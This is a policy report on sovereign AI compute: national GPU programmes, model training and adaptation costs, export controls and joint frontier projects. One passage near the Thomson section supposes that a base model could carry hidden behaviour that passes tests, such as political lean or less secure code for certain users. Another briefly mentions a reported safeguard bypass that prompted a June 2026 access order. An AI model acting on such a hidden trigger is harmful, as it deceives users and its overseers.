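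A threat to withhold memory would also be hard to carry out, because SK hynix and Samsung are private companies that earn a great deal from these sales, and a boycott would push Nvidia towards Micron. More realistically, Korea's memory industry helps protect its access to AI chips. If Washington stopped Korea from buying them, it would risk a dispute with the country whose memory those chips need. That makes a cut-off less likely, but BIS could still require licences, as its withdrawn draft of March 2026 would have done for every country.

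### How large a run each programme could support

The table uses the same method as for earlier clusters, with all the chips working on one run at 40% utilisation:

| Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Days for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 714 |
| India's whole pool, if it were 45,000 H100s | 1.4 × 10^26 | 65 |
| One Korean team's 768 B200s, early 2026 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1,675 |
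| One Korean team's 1,000 B200s, late 2026 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1,286 |
| 10,000 B200s for one Korean team | 7.0 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Korean government's 35,000 B200 equivalents | 2.4 × 10^26 | 37 |

No team in either country has had enough chips for a frontier-scale training run. Sarvam could have done a quarter of the computation for one in its six months, and a Korean team with 1,000 B200s can do about a seventh in the same time.

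Both governments have access to enough chips in total, but no one team could use them all together. India's pool includes weaker chips and belongs to many suppliers, seven of which provided the 15,916 chips added in May 2025. India's largest practical run is therefore much closer to Sarvam's figure than to the pool's total. South Korea's chips are also divided among several hosts, and 8,500 of them are for a scientific supercomputer. The Korean government has started to address this. Its 2026 tender favoured large clusters within a single data centre, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버·삼성 등 5개사, 2조원 정부 GPU 확충 도전장…AWS·MSP 불참 가닥* (2026).

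Bae has said that Korea could build a model on the level of Mythos if each team had 10,000 chips, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little over four months on 10,000 B200s, so the estimate is reasonable for the final run but leaves little compute for experiments. The new frontier programme could pay for more chips. The government paid about $160,000 per chip in 2026, including related equipment, and at that price $3.5 billion would buy about 22,000. If those were as fast as GB300s, they could finish the same run in about 53 days.

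Private companies plan to build far more capacity than either government does. Korean groups have announced 8.4 gigawatts of data centres to be built by 2029, but Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of that capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Many teams or a few

India's programme rewards companies that can find customers or investors to cover the rest of their compute rent. It has helped many users and lets a slow team like Soket continue, but it doesn't push companies towards the frontier. The government may now be starting to favour particular companies. Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* describes a reported plan for the government to take 1–2% of Sarvam in exchange for compute. Jaspreet Bindra, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks such stakes should be exceptions and that shared infrastructure should come first.

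South Korea's competition rewards teams that have a large company behind them and can show a good model every six months. The deadlines seem to have worked, since four teams produced internationally recognised models within about a year, but choosing among those teams worked less well.

The Korean results support starting with many teams. Motif was not among the original five, and a government that backed only one company in 2025 would almost certainly have chosen a bigger one. The teams' scores ranged from 31 to 47 despite similar state support. LG and SK Telecom could also draw on their own resources, so more money doesn't explain Motif's lead.

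Concentrating chips in one team brings only a modest gain. If Korea gave all three remaining teams' chips to one of them, that team would have three times as much compute, which is worth about four months of progress at the frontier by Ho and colleagues' formula. Choosing a weaker team could easily set Korea back by more than that.

At the other extreme, chips spread over hundreds of projects can't train a large model at all, and the Korean figures suggest that many small users leave them idle. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer one way to think about this. They model a country's control over its own AI models as

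M = 1 − e^(−a × spending on models) + θ × D × C

with a maximum of 1. D and C are the country's capacity in data and compute, each between 0 and 1, a measures how effective the spending is, and θ how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, extra chips achieve little in a country that lacks data. The formula is a planning aid without measured values, but the same reasoning applies to skilled people, whom it leaves out.

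A sensible programme would therefore give several teams a few hundred to a few thousand chips each, test their models blind, and fund a frontier-scale run for the best one. South Korea has given several teams chips on this scale and has the budget for a frontier-scale run. But it has already eliminated the team with the highest benchmark score and has not said how it will choose who gets the $3.5 billion.

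## Training and adapting models with small national budgets

A country that can't afford tens of thousands of chips can still train a useful model on a few thousand, or improve an existing one on a few hundred. Switzerland took the first approach with Apertus, a family of language models developed by its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

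### Apertus

The larger Apertus model came out in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Either figure is about a fifteenth of the compute used in a frontier-scale run.

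The team used 2,048 and later 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200s in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours over roughly three months, which would cost $16 million at $2.74 an hour, the price of a rented H100 in October 2026. Utilisation works out at 31%, based on chip-hours that exclude failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a realistic plan for repeating the run is 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. That would cost $24 million at the same hourly price and bring utilisation down to 21%.

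The team used only openly available text and excluded every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where the text came from an older copy. The data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation during training. This worked well except for texts like the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear online in many slightly different versions.

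Everything about Apertus is public, including the data and the code. The price of the strict approach shows in a comparison with two open-weight models of about the same size, from Meta and Alibaba. Scores are percentages:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
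| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

In the last row, an American model of the same size outperformed Apertus on knowledge of Switzerland, which is awkward for a national model. However, Apertus was better than Llama at translating to and from Romansh, the least spoken of the country's four national languages.

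Meta trained its model on about as many tokens, so compute can't explain these gaps. The data rules probably explain part of them. The team also skipped reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which would have helped with mathematics and code. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Swissinfo, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, a model trained with a fifteenth of the compute should be only about ten months behind.

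### What went wrong on the way

Most of the trouble came from using a machine built for other kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems from the supercomputing centre's side. Training speed varied widely from run to run because other users' jobs competed for the same storage, until the engineers moved the data to faster disks. Nodes kept crashing because of a Linux kernel bug that had been fixed in 2022 but was still present in the newest kernel approved for Alps. Copies of files filled up the chips' own memory, and a faulty Nvidia software library made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start.

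Preparing the project's text also slowed the shared storage for everyone. When the team checked websites for opt-outs, internet providers mistook the traffic for a cyberattack and could have blocked the whole centre.

Some of the mistakes were scientific. Late in training, the team tried 8-bit numbers, which made training 26% faster, but after 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped and the team went back to 16-bit. The team also suspects that it set the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, but it had no time to test other values at scale. A second attempt would avoid many of these mistakes, which is a decent argument for a country to make several models rather than one.

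### What followed

The Swiss team built its second generation of models by training the first ones further (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). It trained the large model on 2 trillion more tokens and a smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, on 4 trillion more. The large model's additional training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used in its original run. The team also used reinforcement learning on both models, which can now take in images and sound and read documents four times as long. They beat their predecessors on nearly every test, but Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

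Swissinfo counts four million downloads of Apertus, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived models. The canton of Ticino uses a version of the small model to translate administrative documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* says Artificialy fine-tuned it for the job. This lets the canton translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider (CSCS, 2026). AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it could check the model's training data. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a chatbot for the city's residents but has not yet used it for a client, mainly because its answers too often go beyond the sources they should be based on.

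Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027. The project already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public compute, and its community lead acknowledges this is a matter of debate.

### The sums for Brazil and Mexico

Few countries have a machine like Alps. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would have to buy to train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek's R1, in 90 or 150 days. The paper calls such a model "strategically sufficient", meaning below the frontier but good enough for schools, courts and government offices. The estimated cost is $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s, the previous generation.

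The study's compute budget of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is sound. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the study's 10 trillion tokens, which leaves some room. But the study underestimates the number of chips needed. It assumes that H100s process 8-bit numbers at 55% of their peak speed, which gives 350 chips for 90 days, or 760,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek, which did use 8-bit numbers, reported 2.8 million chip-hours for a run only a tenth larger, on chips with the same peak speed. Its chips therefore ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed, and Apertus achieved nearly the same.

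The table gives the cost of the hardware with the study's own prices ($33,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an A100, plus 30% for servers and other parts), first with its assumptions and then with both chips at a third of their 16-bit peak:

| Scenario | Chips, study's assumptions | Cost | Chips at a third of 16-bit peak | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $15 million | 1,180 | $51 million | 1.4 MW |
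| H100, 150 days | 210 | $9 million | 710 | $30 million | 0.8 MW |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $35 million | 3,750 | $58 million | 2.5 MW |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $21 million | 2,250 | $35 million | 1.5 MW |

Even with the study's assumptions, these costs are about 8% above its published totals. Brazil's would be higher still because of its 16% import duty. Malagon and colleagues mention the duty but seem to have left it out of their totals, which are almost identical for Brazil and Mexico. Fewer chips running for longer use the same amount of electricity, so a longer schedule doesn't save any, contrary to what they claim.

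The main conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. Malagon and colleagues set a ceiling of $52 million, based on a Mexican programme to bring the internet to everyone. With realistic chip counts, 90 days on H100s costs slightly less than this in Mexico and more in Brazil. Power is a smaller concern, because all four scenarios stay far below the 10 MW at which a site in a city usually needs its own substation. Three scenarios do exceed the 1 MW that Malagon and colleagues consider easy to connect.

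Older chips can replace newer ones if they run for longer, but choosing them doesn't save money. In the study's figures, using A100s for 150 days costs more than using H100s for 90. With realistic chip counts, the 150-day A100 run costs less than the 90-day H100 run, but running H100s for 150 days is cheaper still. The saving comes from the extra time, whichever chip a country buys, so the study is right to call the schedule a policy lever. There are limits to extending it, however. If algorithms keep improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a year-long run would end with a model that others could by then train with a sixth of the compute.

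A100s made sense mainly as a fallback for countries that couldn't get H100s, but they no longer serve that purpose for Brazil. Since November 2026, Brazilian buyers have needed an American licence for advanced chips, including the A100, whose total processing performance of about 5,000 (312 × 16) is just above the threshold of 4,800. The rule covers five countries, and Mexico is not one of them.

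Either country would do much better to rent compute if it wants only one model. At DeepSeek's rate, the training run needs about 2.5 million chip-hours, which cost $7 million at October's price. These figures exclude staff, data and the experiments that usually take more compute than the final run. Matching DeepSeek's compute also does not guarantee a model as good. Apertus used more than twice as much compute as the study allows for, but fell well short of the good open-weight models of its day.

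### Thomson: improving a model that already exists

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and owns the Reuters news agency, instead started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 and trained it further for work in law, tax and journalism. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) present this approach in *Thomson* as a blueprint for institutions that want a model of their own.

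The team adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of using a method like LoRA. They trained it first on cleaned and rephrased text, then with examples and reinforcement learning, including long research tasks in which the model searched for documents and was rewarded for accurate citations. Legal and tax experts supplied material on subjects that the existing data covered thinly. The team re-tested general skills at each stage, because new training tends to make a model forget some of what it learned earlier.

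The team had at most 36 engineers and scientists and never used more than 368 B200s. In the three weeks of the final run, those chips could deliver no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Apertus. Chen and colleagues put the run's cost at under $450,000. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about $2.40 per chip-hour, and at the market price of late November 2026 the same run would cost nearly $1.8 million. This difference is small compared with the whole project's cost of about $40 million, most of which went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can use again.

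| Area | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | +5.1 |
| Multi-step legal tasks (Harvey) | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | +3.2 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | +3.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 77.6 | 78.4 | +0.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | −0.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
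| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 |

Thomson averages 78.5 across all tests, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of several other leading models. The company ran the tests itself and chose many of them to match its own business, so the results somewhat overstate how well Thomson compares with Claude as a general model. They are more useful for measuring how further training changed Qwen3.5, because the company tested Qwen3.5 and Thomson with the same prompts and graders.

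Chen and colleagues say they almost eliminated forgetting and improved skills they hadn't targeted. The first claim is roughly fair because the losses in the table are mostly small, though a government would care about a drop in factual accuracy. The second claim is weaker. Thomson gained 3.3 points on average over nine general skills, but only 0.9 points if we exclude work with long documents, which lawyers need anyway.

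### What adaptation can and can't supply

Adaptation works best for language, provided someone collects the text. In a blind test, bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. The small Apertus model scored 52% in version 1.0 and 77% in version 1.5, which had special training for Romansh. Two European models, EuroLLM and Ministral, scored 3.5% and zero. But Apertus's scores for two Swiss German dialects stayed at around 30%, and its Hindi score fell from 75.5% to 69.5%. The raters came from the developers and their contacts, which calls for some caution, but a gap as wide as the one for Sursilvan is hard to attribute to bias.

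Law and administrative practice are also good candidates, as Thomson shows. Many local facts are poor candidates because they change. In Liip's test, Apertus gave a wrong population for Zurich partly because the search software had supplied an out-of-date source. A government that wants correct answers about this year's tax rates should pay for a well-maintained database that the model can search, which is cheaper than retraining and easier to correct.

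General ability comes mostly from the base model. Thomson scores 39.9 on programming after further training, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 66.8, so a ministry that wants a model to write software should start from a different one. Further training can also raise general ability, as OpenAI's o1 showed, but that takes far more skill than teaching a model a country's contract law.

Adapting a model also doesn't show a government how the base model was made. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control over the data used to train Qwen3.5. They did change its answers to political questions, as the neutrality score shows. But a test covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and a model could pass it and still lean one way on some other subject, or write less secure code for certain users. Nobody has shown that Qwen3.5 does this, but its users can't rule it out by reading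 the training data, as they could with Apertus.

Even Apertus isn't entirely free of this problem. Its developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the judge to score thousands of answers when they trained it to follow the Swiss AI Charter, a published list of principles for its behaviour.

### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

Thomson, Humain's Arabic model and the first K2 Think all started from the weights of Chinese models. The Chinese developers publish those weights for commercial reasons that could change, and some licences are already getting stricter.

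A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it, because the developer can't switch it off or make it worse. If open-weight releases stopped, the model would still work, but the four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models would grow by a month every month. Further training could make up some of that gap. Chen and colleagues estimate that theirs was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading companies, but that is their most favourable figure, and a country couldn't count on repeating the gain with the same old base model.

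How much this matters depends on the task. Ticino's translator will probably be nearly as useful in three years as it is now. A model used to find security flaws in government software could be inadequate within a year, because it has to keep up with attackers who use the newest models.

Other suppliers include Mistral in France and Motif in South Korea, and Google and OpenAI have published the weights of smaller models. A country can switch models more easily if it keeps its training texts, expert examples and tests separate from any one model, because it can then repeat the work on a new base model. This is probably the most useful lesson from Thomson, whose developers expect their methods to work on other open models too.

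Training a new base model would cost far more than adapting an existing one. A final run the size of Mistral Large 4's would probably cost $17–58 million in H100 rental, and several times that with experiments. That is beyond most small research budgets, but a determined government could afford it. The government would also need a team trained beforehand, which Switzerland gained by building its 70-billion-parameter model, despite the model's weak scores.

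## What owning, renting or sharing compute leaves in others' hands

Every way of getting compute leaves someone abroad with some power over it. The options differ in who could stop a half-finished training run, and how fast. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, but a government can't stop chips that are already running by refusing to license new ones.

### Who could stop a run

Refusing or revoking a chip licence mainly threatens a developer's next cluster. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and in May 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. Revocation stops deliveries, but a developer that already has its 32,500 H100s can finish its 90-day run and keep training on them for as long as they are useful. A developer that has received only half the chips can still do the run in 180 days.

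A change in the terms can affect chips that a company already owns. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires licences even for old chips in data centres that serve Chinese developers above its limit. BIS can also write to a single company and impose a licence requirement that takes effect immediately. Neither step disables the chips, so both depend on the operator complying. Most operators will, because they want to buy more American chips.

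Future hardware could enforce such orders automatically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that would start a large job only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, giving each party a veto. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch.

A cluster cut off from spare parts would lose chips slowly. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3.1 run. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, which is too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, a cluster without replacements would lose about 2% of its chips during a 90-day run and about a third over four years. A careful owner keeps spares, which would delay these losses. A lack of software updates also causes gradual damage. The cluster keeps working, but security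 holes stay open and newer model designs may run badly.

The fastest way for a government to cut off a developer's compute is to order the company that operates the chips to stop service. American companies must follow American sanctions and court orders wherever their data centres are, and other governments' rules can have a similar effect. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A developer whose provider suspends service loses access to the chips, and also loses its half-trained model if the only copy is on the provider's disks. Saving a daily copy elsewhere limits the lost training to a day's work, but the developer still has to find thousands of other chips.

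Access to closed models matters less for training, unless the developer fine-tunes one through its owner's service or uses one to write and grade training data. In those cases, the work stops immediately if the owner withdraws access.

The table shows roughly how soon each control could stop a run already under way. Every row except the fourth is for a developer training its own model or an open-weight one.

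| Arrangement | New chip licence refused | Terms changed for existing chips | Parts and updates withheld | Order under the operator's home law | Closed model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips at home, no licence needed (Mistral) | No effect on this run | Months, if at all | Years | No foreign operator | No effect |
| Own chips at home, licence with conditions (Humain) | No effect on this run | Days to months | Years | No foreign operator | No effect |
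| An American company's chips, at home or abroad | No effect on this run | Days to months | Years | Hours | No effect |
| Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer | No effect on this run | Days to months | Years | Hours | Hours |
| Jointly owned cluster in the United States | Not relevant | Depends on the agreement | Not relevant | Hours | No effect |

Even in the first row, the owner's government or power company can stop the run. A foreign army can too, as the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed.

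### The order of June 2026

The last column was mostly theoretical until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the trigger was a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

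Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers who used them through the big cloud platforms. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised model. On 1 July foreign users regained access to the more widely used model, with stricter safeguards.

Even the Diffusion Rule had let foreign customers use such models over the internet. The June order went further and needed no new law. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to a frontier model can now end within days, without published criteria and usually without compensation. They expect this to happen again, partly because other leading developers have reportedly given the government a say over who may use their most advanced systems. China could restrict its companies' future models in the same way.

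This is a single case, and most users had a model back in less than three weeks. But on 12 June, a company that had built its software around Fable had no way of knowing the wait would be that short.

### What national programmes still depend on

Owning chips protects a training run from the controls that take effect fastest, but the owner still depends on suppliers for the next generation of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski find some foreign dependence in every national programme they examine. Japan pays for a few domestic models and clusters as a fallback and otherwise relies on global supply chains. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract data centres, but the platforms and hardware are foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner. Four fifths of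 those projects involve Americans.

Suppliers nevertheless market such projects as sovereign. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the companies that sell "sovereign" clouds, models and AI factories with the British and American oil companies that held concessions in the Middle East in the twentieth century. In both cases, a foreign company controls the technology on another state's territory. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because oil companies bought something the host had, while AI companies sell something it lacks. A government can therefore refuse the deal more easily, at least until it has moved its ministries onto the supplier's system. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer.

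Some kinds of control are affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open-weight or licensed models in government and essential services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They put a fine-tuned national model at less than $10 million, and staff to test and operate models at tens of millions a year.

They also advise governments to store model weights on their own disks and to have enough chips to run them, since a download site can close as easily as an online service. One copy of even a very large model is cheap to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At $60,000 each, roughly what Mistral borrowed per GB300, 64 chips would cost just under $4 million. Serving a whole government would take many more chips.

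Britain is following roughly this plan. It has a £500 million programme to back domestic AI firms, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI. Neither effort kept American models available to British users in June. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider Britain's remaining exposure mainly a diplomatic problem and want governments to negotiate for advance notice, published criteria and exemptions for allies.

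### Export packages and Pax Silica

President Trump created a programme by executive order in July 2025 to export American AI technology to partner countries. Groups of American companies can propose complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees.

A country that buys such a package gets a working system without having to assemble one, but it also gives one foreign government leverage over the chips, the operator and the models at once. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that buyers should insist on fallback purchase rights and enforceable guarantees of continued service.

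Pax Silica, a group of countries led by the US State Department, is a looser arrangement. The department announced it in December 2025 to secure supplies of silicon and other minerals for chips, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

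The United States and nine partners pledged to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure together. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI systems. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the agreement the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

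The State Department's summary of the declaration mentions no chip quotas or supply guarantees. Signing it did not protect Singapore, which BIS named among the five higher-risk countries in a rule released the next day. The UAE and Qatar negotiated better terms separately with Washington.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, four days after BIS released that rule, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said China would otherwise take all of them. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet told his officials and gave no rate or date. He mentioned Finland, where Google had announced a $15 billion investment in September, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*.

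Trump's threat to tax companies that build data centers abroad may never become law. *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that Congress has the power to tax and that Trump did not say what authority he would use. But *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports a broader aim of keeping the most advanced AI in American hands. A later administration could pursue the same aim with a better plan.

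A tax would also work against the November rule, which leaves renting from American companies as the quickest way for a ministry in Malaysia or Brazil to get compute. A heavy tax on those companies' local data centres would make it hard for the ministry to rent as well as to buy.

India has less to fear from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) than from the tax Trump has threatened on AI data centres. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* puts the country's planned data centre investment at nearly $160 billion, much of it from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In Australia, Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society told Information Age that a country has "a lease", not sovereignty, if its AI plans depend on one press conference in Washington.

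*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, in The National, suggests that a tax could speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Local companies would face fewer American competitors, but they would be competing for a much smaller market, because American companies are the main tenants for most of the planned Gulf capacity.

### What a delay costs

Whether a tax would keep companies at home depends on how much they gain by going abroad. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimated the value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries. They assumed that a large cloud company fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their model adds up twelve years of discounted cash flow and a final value of eight times average yearly earnings. An American site comes out at about $10 billion. They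 then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Loss in value of the American site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |

The site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that because most of the money comes in later. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue, so it matters less than many governments assume.

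Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their ranking follows these times closely. The UAE comes first, 3.5% above the United States, with Finland, Canada and India next and Germany last. The UAE's result doesn't account for the war with Iran. A long war, with a year's delay and expensive insurance, would put it sixth.

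The UAE's lead is worth about $350 million. A 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so a one-off 10% tax on that cost would more than cancel the value of the lead. Waiting for an export licence also causes delay. If a Malaysian company's building is ready but its chips arrive six months late, the company would lose of the order of $350 million by the American figures, while a nearby American competitor that needs no licence would lose nothing.

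Ranking delay above electricity depends on high rents. The model uses a rent of $10 an hour for each GB200, which is close to the B200's market price in late November 2026 but several times what a chip costs its owner. If rents fell, a delay would cost less and electricity would matter more, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge.

They advise governments to shorten permit and grid queues instead of subsidising electricity. They also want the United States to lead a loose coalition of democracies that would share the building of data centres and avoid relying too heavily on the Gulf. Members could get better access to chips under a version of the Diffusion Rule that allies helped negotiate. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary whose department wrote the original rule.

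A host country can tax and inspect a data centre and set rules for its operator, which it can't do when it rents chips in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and compare hosts' potential power to that of the oil exporters' group OPEC. They argue that even a few per cent of the world's compute would give a country or bloc leverage if it could credibly threaten to take the chips offline. This is less convincing, because OPEC's members control their own oil, whereas American companies own many of the chips outside the United States and could move much of the work elsewhere. A host that shut the chips down would also deter future investors.

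### Jointly owned frontier projects

Several countries could instead pay for one cluster together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter programme a better model, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would want to exclude their adversaries. The United States leads that programme, and allies get work and access according to what they pay.

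In Belfield's version, the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the leading AI laboratories would form a public-private partnership. It would buy the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, the partnership would build a larger cluster. Eventually it might get the newest chips first, and private laboratories would join it or train smaller models.

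In 2024, Belfield expected training runs to reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on a site that would need 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars. The power figure looks much too low. At 40% utilisation, finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 13 million GB300s, which would draw 26 gigawatts and, with their data centres, cost close to $1 trillion. More efficient chips would reduce these figures. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 models, training runs haven't grown as fast as Belfield expected.

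A smaller project looks affordable if countries share the cost. If ten countries each paid the $3.5 billion that South Korea has budgeted for its frontier programme, they could build a site of about 0.9 gigawatts with 460,000 GB300s. That is roughly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic will have several times more by the time such a site could open, but none of the ten countries could build a site close to that size alone.

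The members would then have to agree on who decides what to train. Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that partly reflect contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield therefore thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions after consulting the others, who could object or leave.

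A member that has already paid gains little leverage by threatening to leave. Belfield proposes placing the clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies, so a departing country would leave its chips behind. The threat is stronger before each new round of funding, which gives allies a good reason to pay in stages.

The hardest question is who holds the weights. Belfield suggests that the partnership could keep them and let members use the model over the internet, which is safer against theft but exposes members to a sudden cut-off like that of June 2026. Alternatively, it could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country to adapt and run themselves. A member could then keep using the model after a dispute, but each extra copy would add to the risk of theft, and inspectors would have to check that nobody passed it on. A compromise would be for each member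 to store an encrypted copy, with the keys divided among several members so that no single government could block access.

In Belfield's judgement, an allied project ranks above private and national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Such a project looks less feasible now than in 2024, because an administration that threatens to tax data centres in Finland is unlikely to share control of a frontier model.

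US allies could attempt a joint project without the United States. They have ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and plenty of researchers, but Belfield considers this second-best, partly because the East Asian members depend on the United States for their defence. Smaller joint projects already exist, such as EuroHPC's supercomputers and a 2026 project in India with UAE financing and American chips.

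### Should a country train its own frontier model?

The best argument for a national frontier model is that access to foreign ones can end suddenly and the substitutes are weakest in cybersecurity, where a country may need them most. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, one such substitute, a set of 41 recent flaws in a browser component. K3 exploited none of them to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from them. Still, a country without those models would defend its networks with weaker tools, while attackers might use the stronger ones through ordinary commercial accounts.

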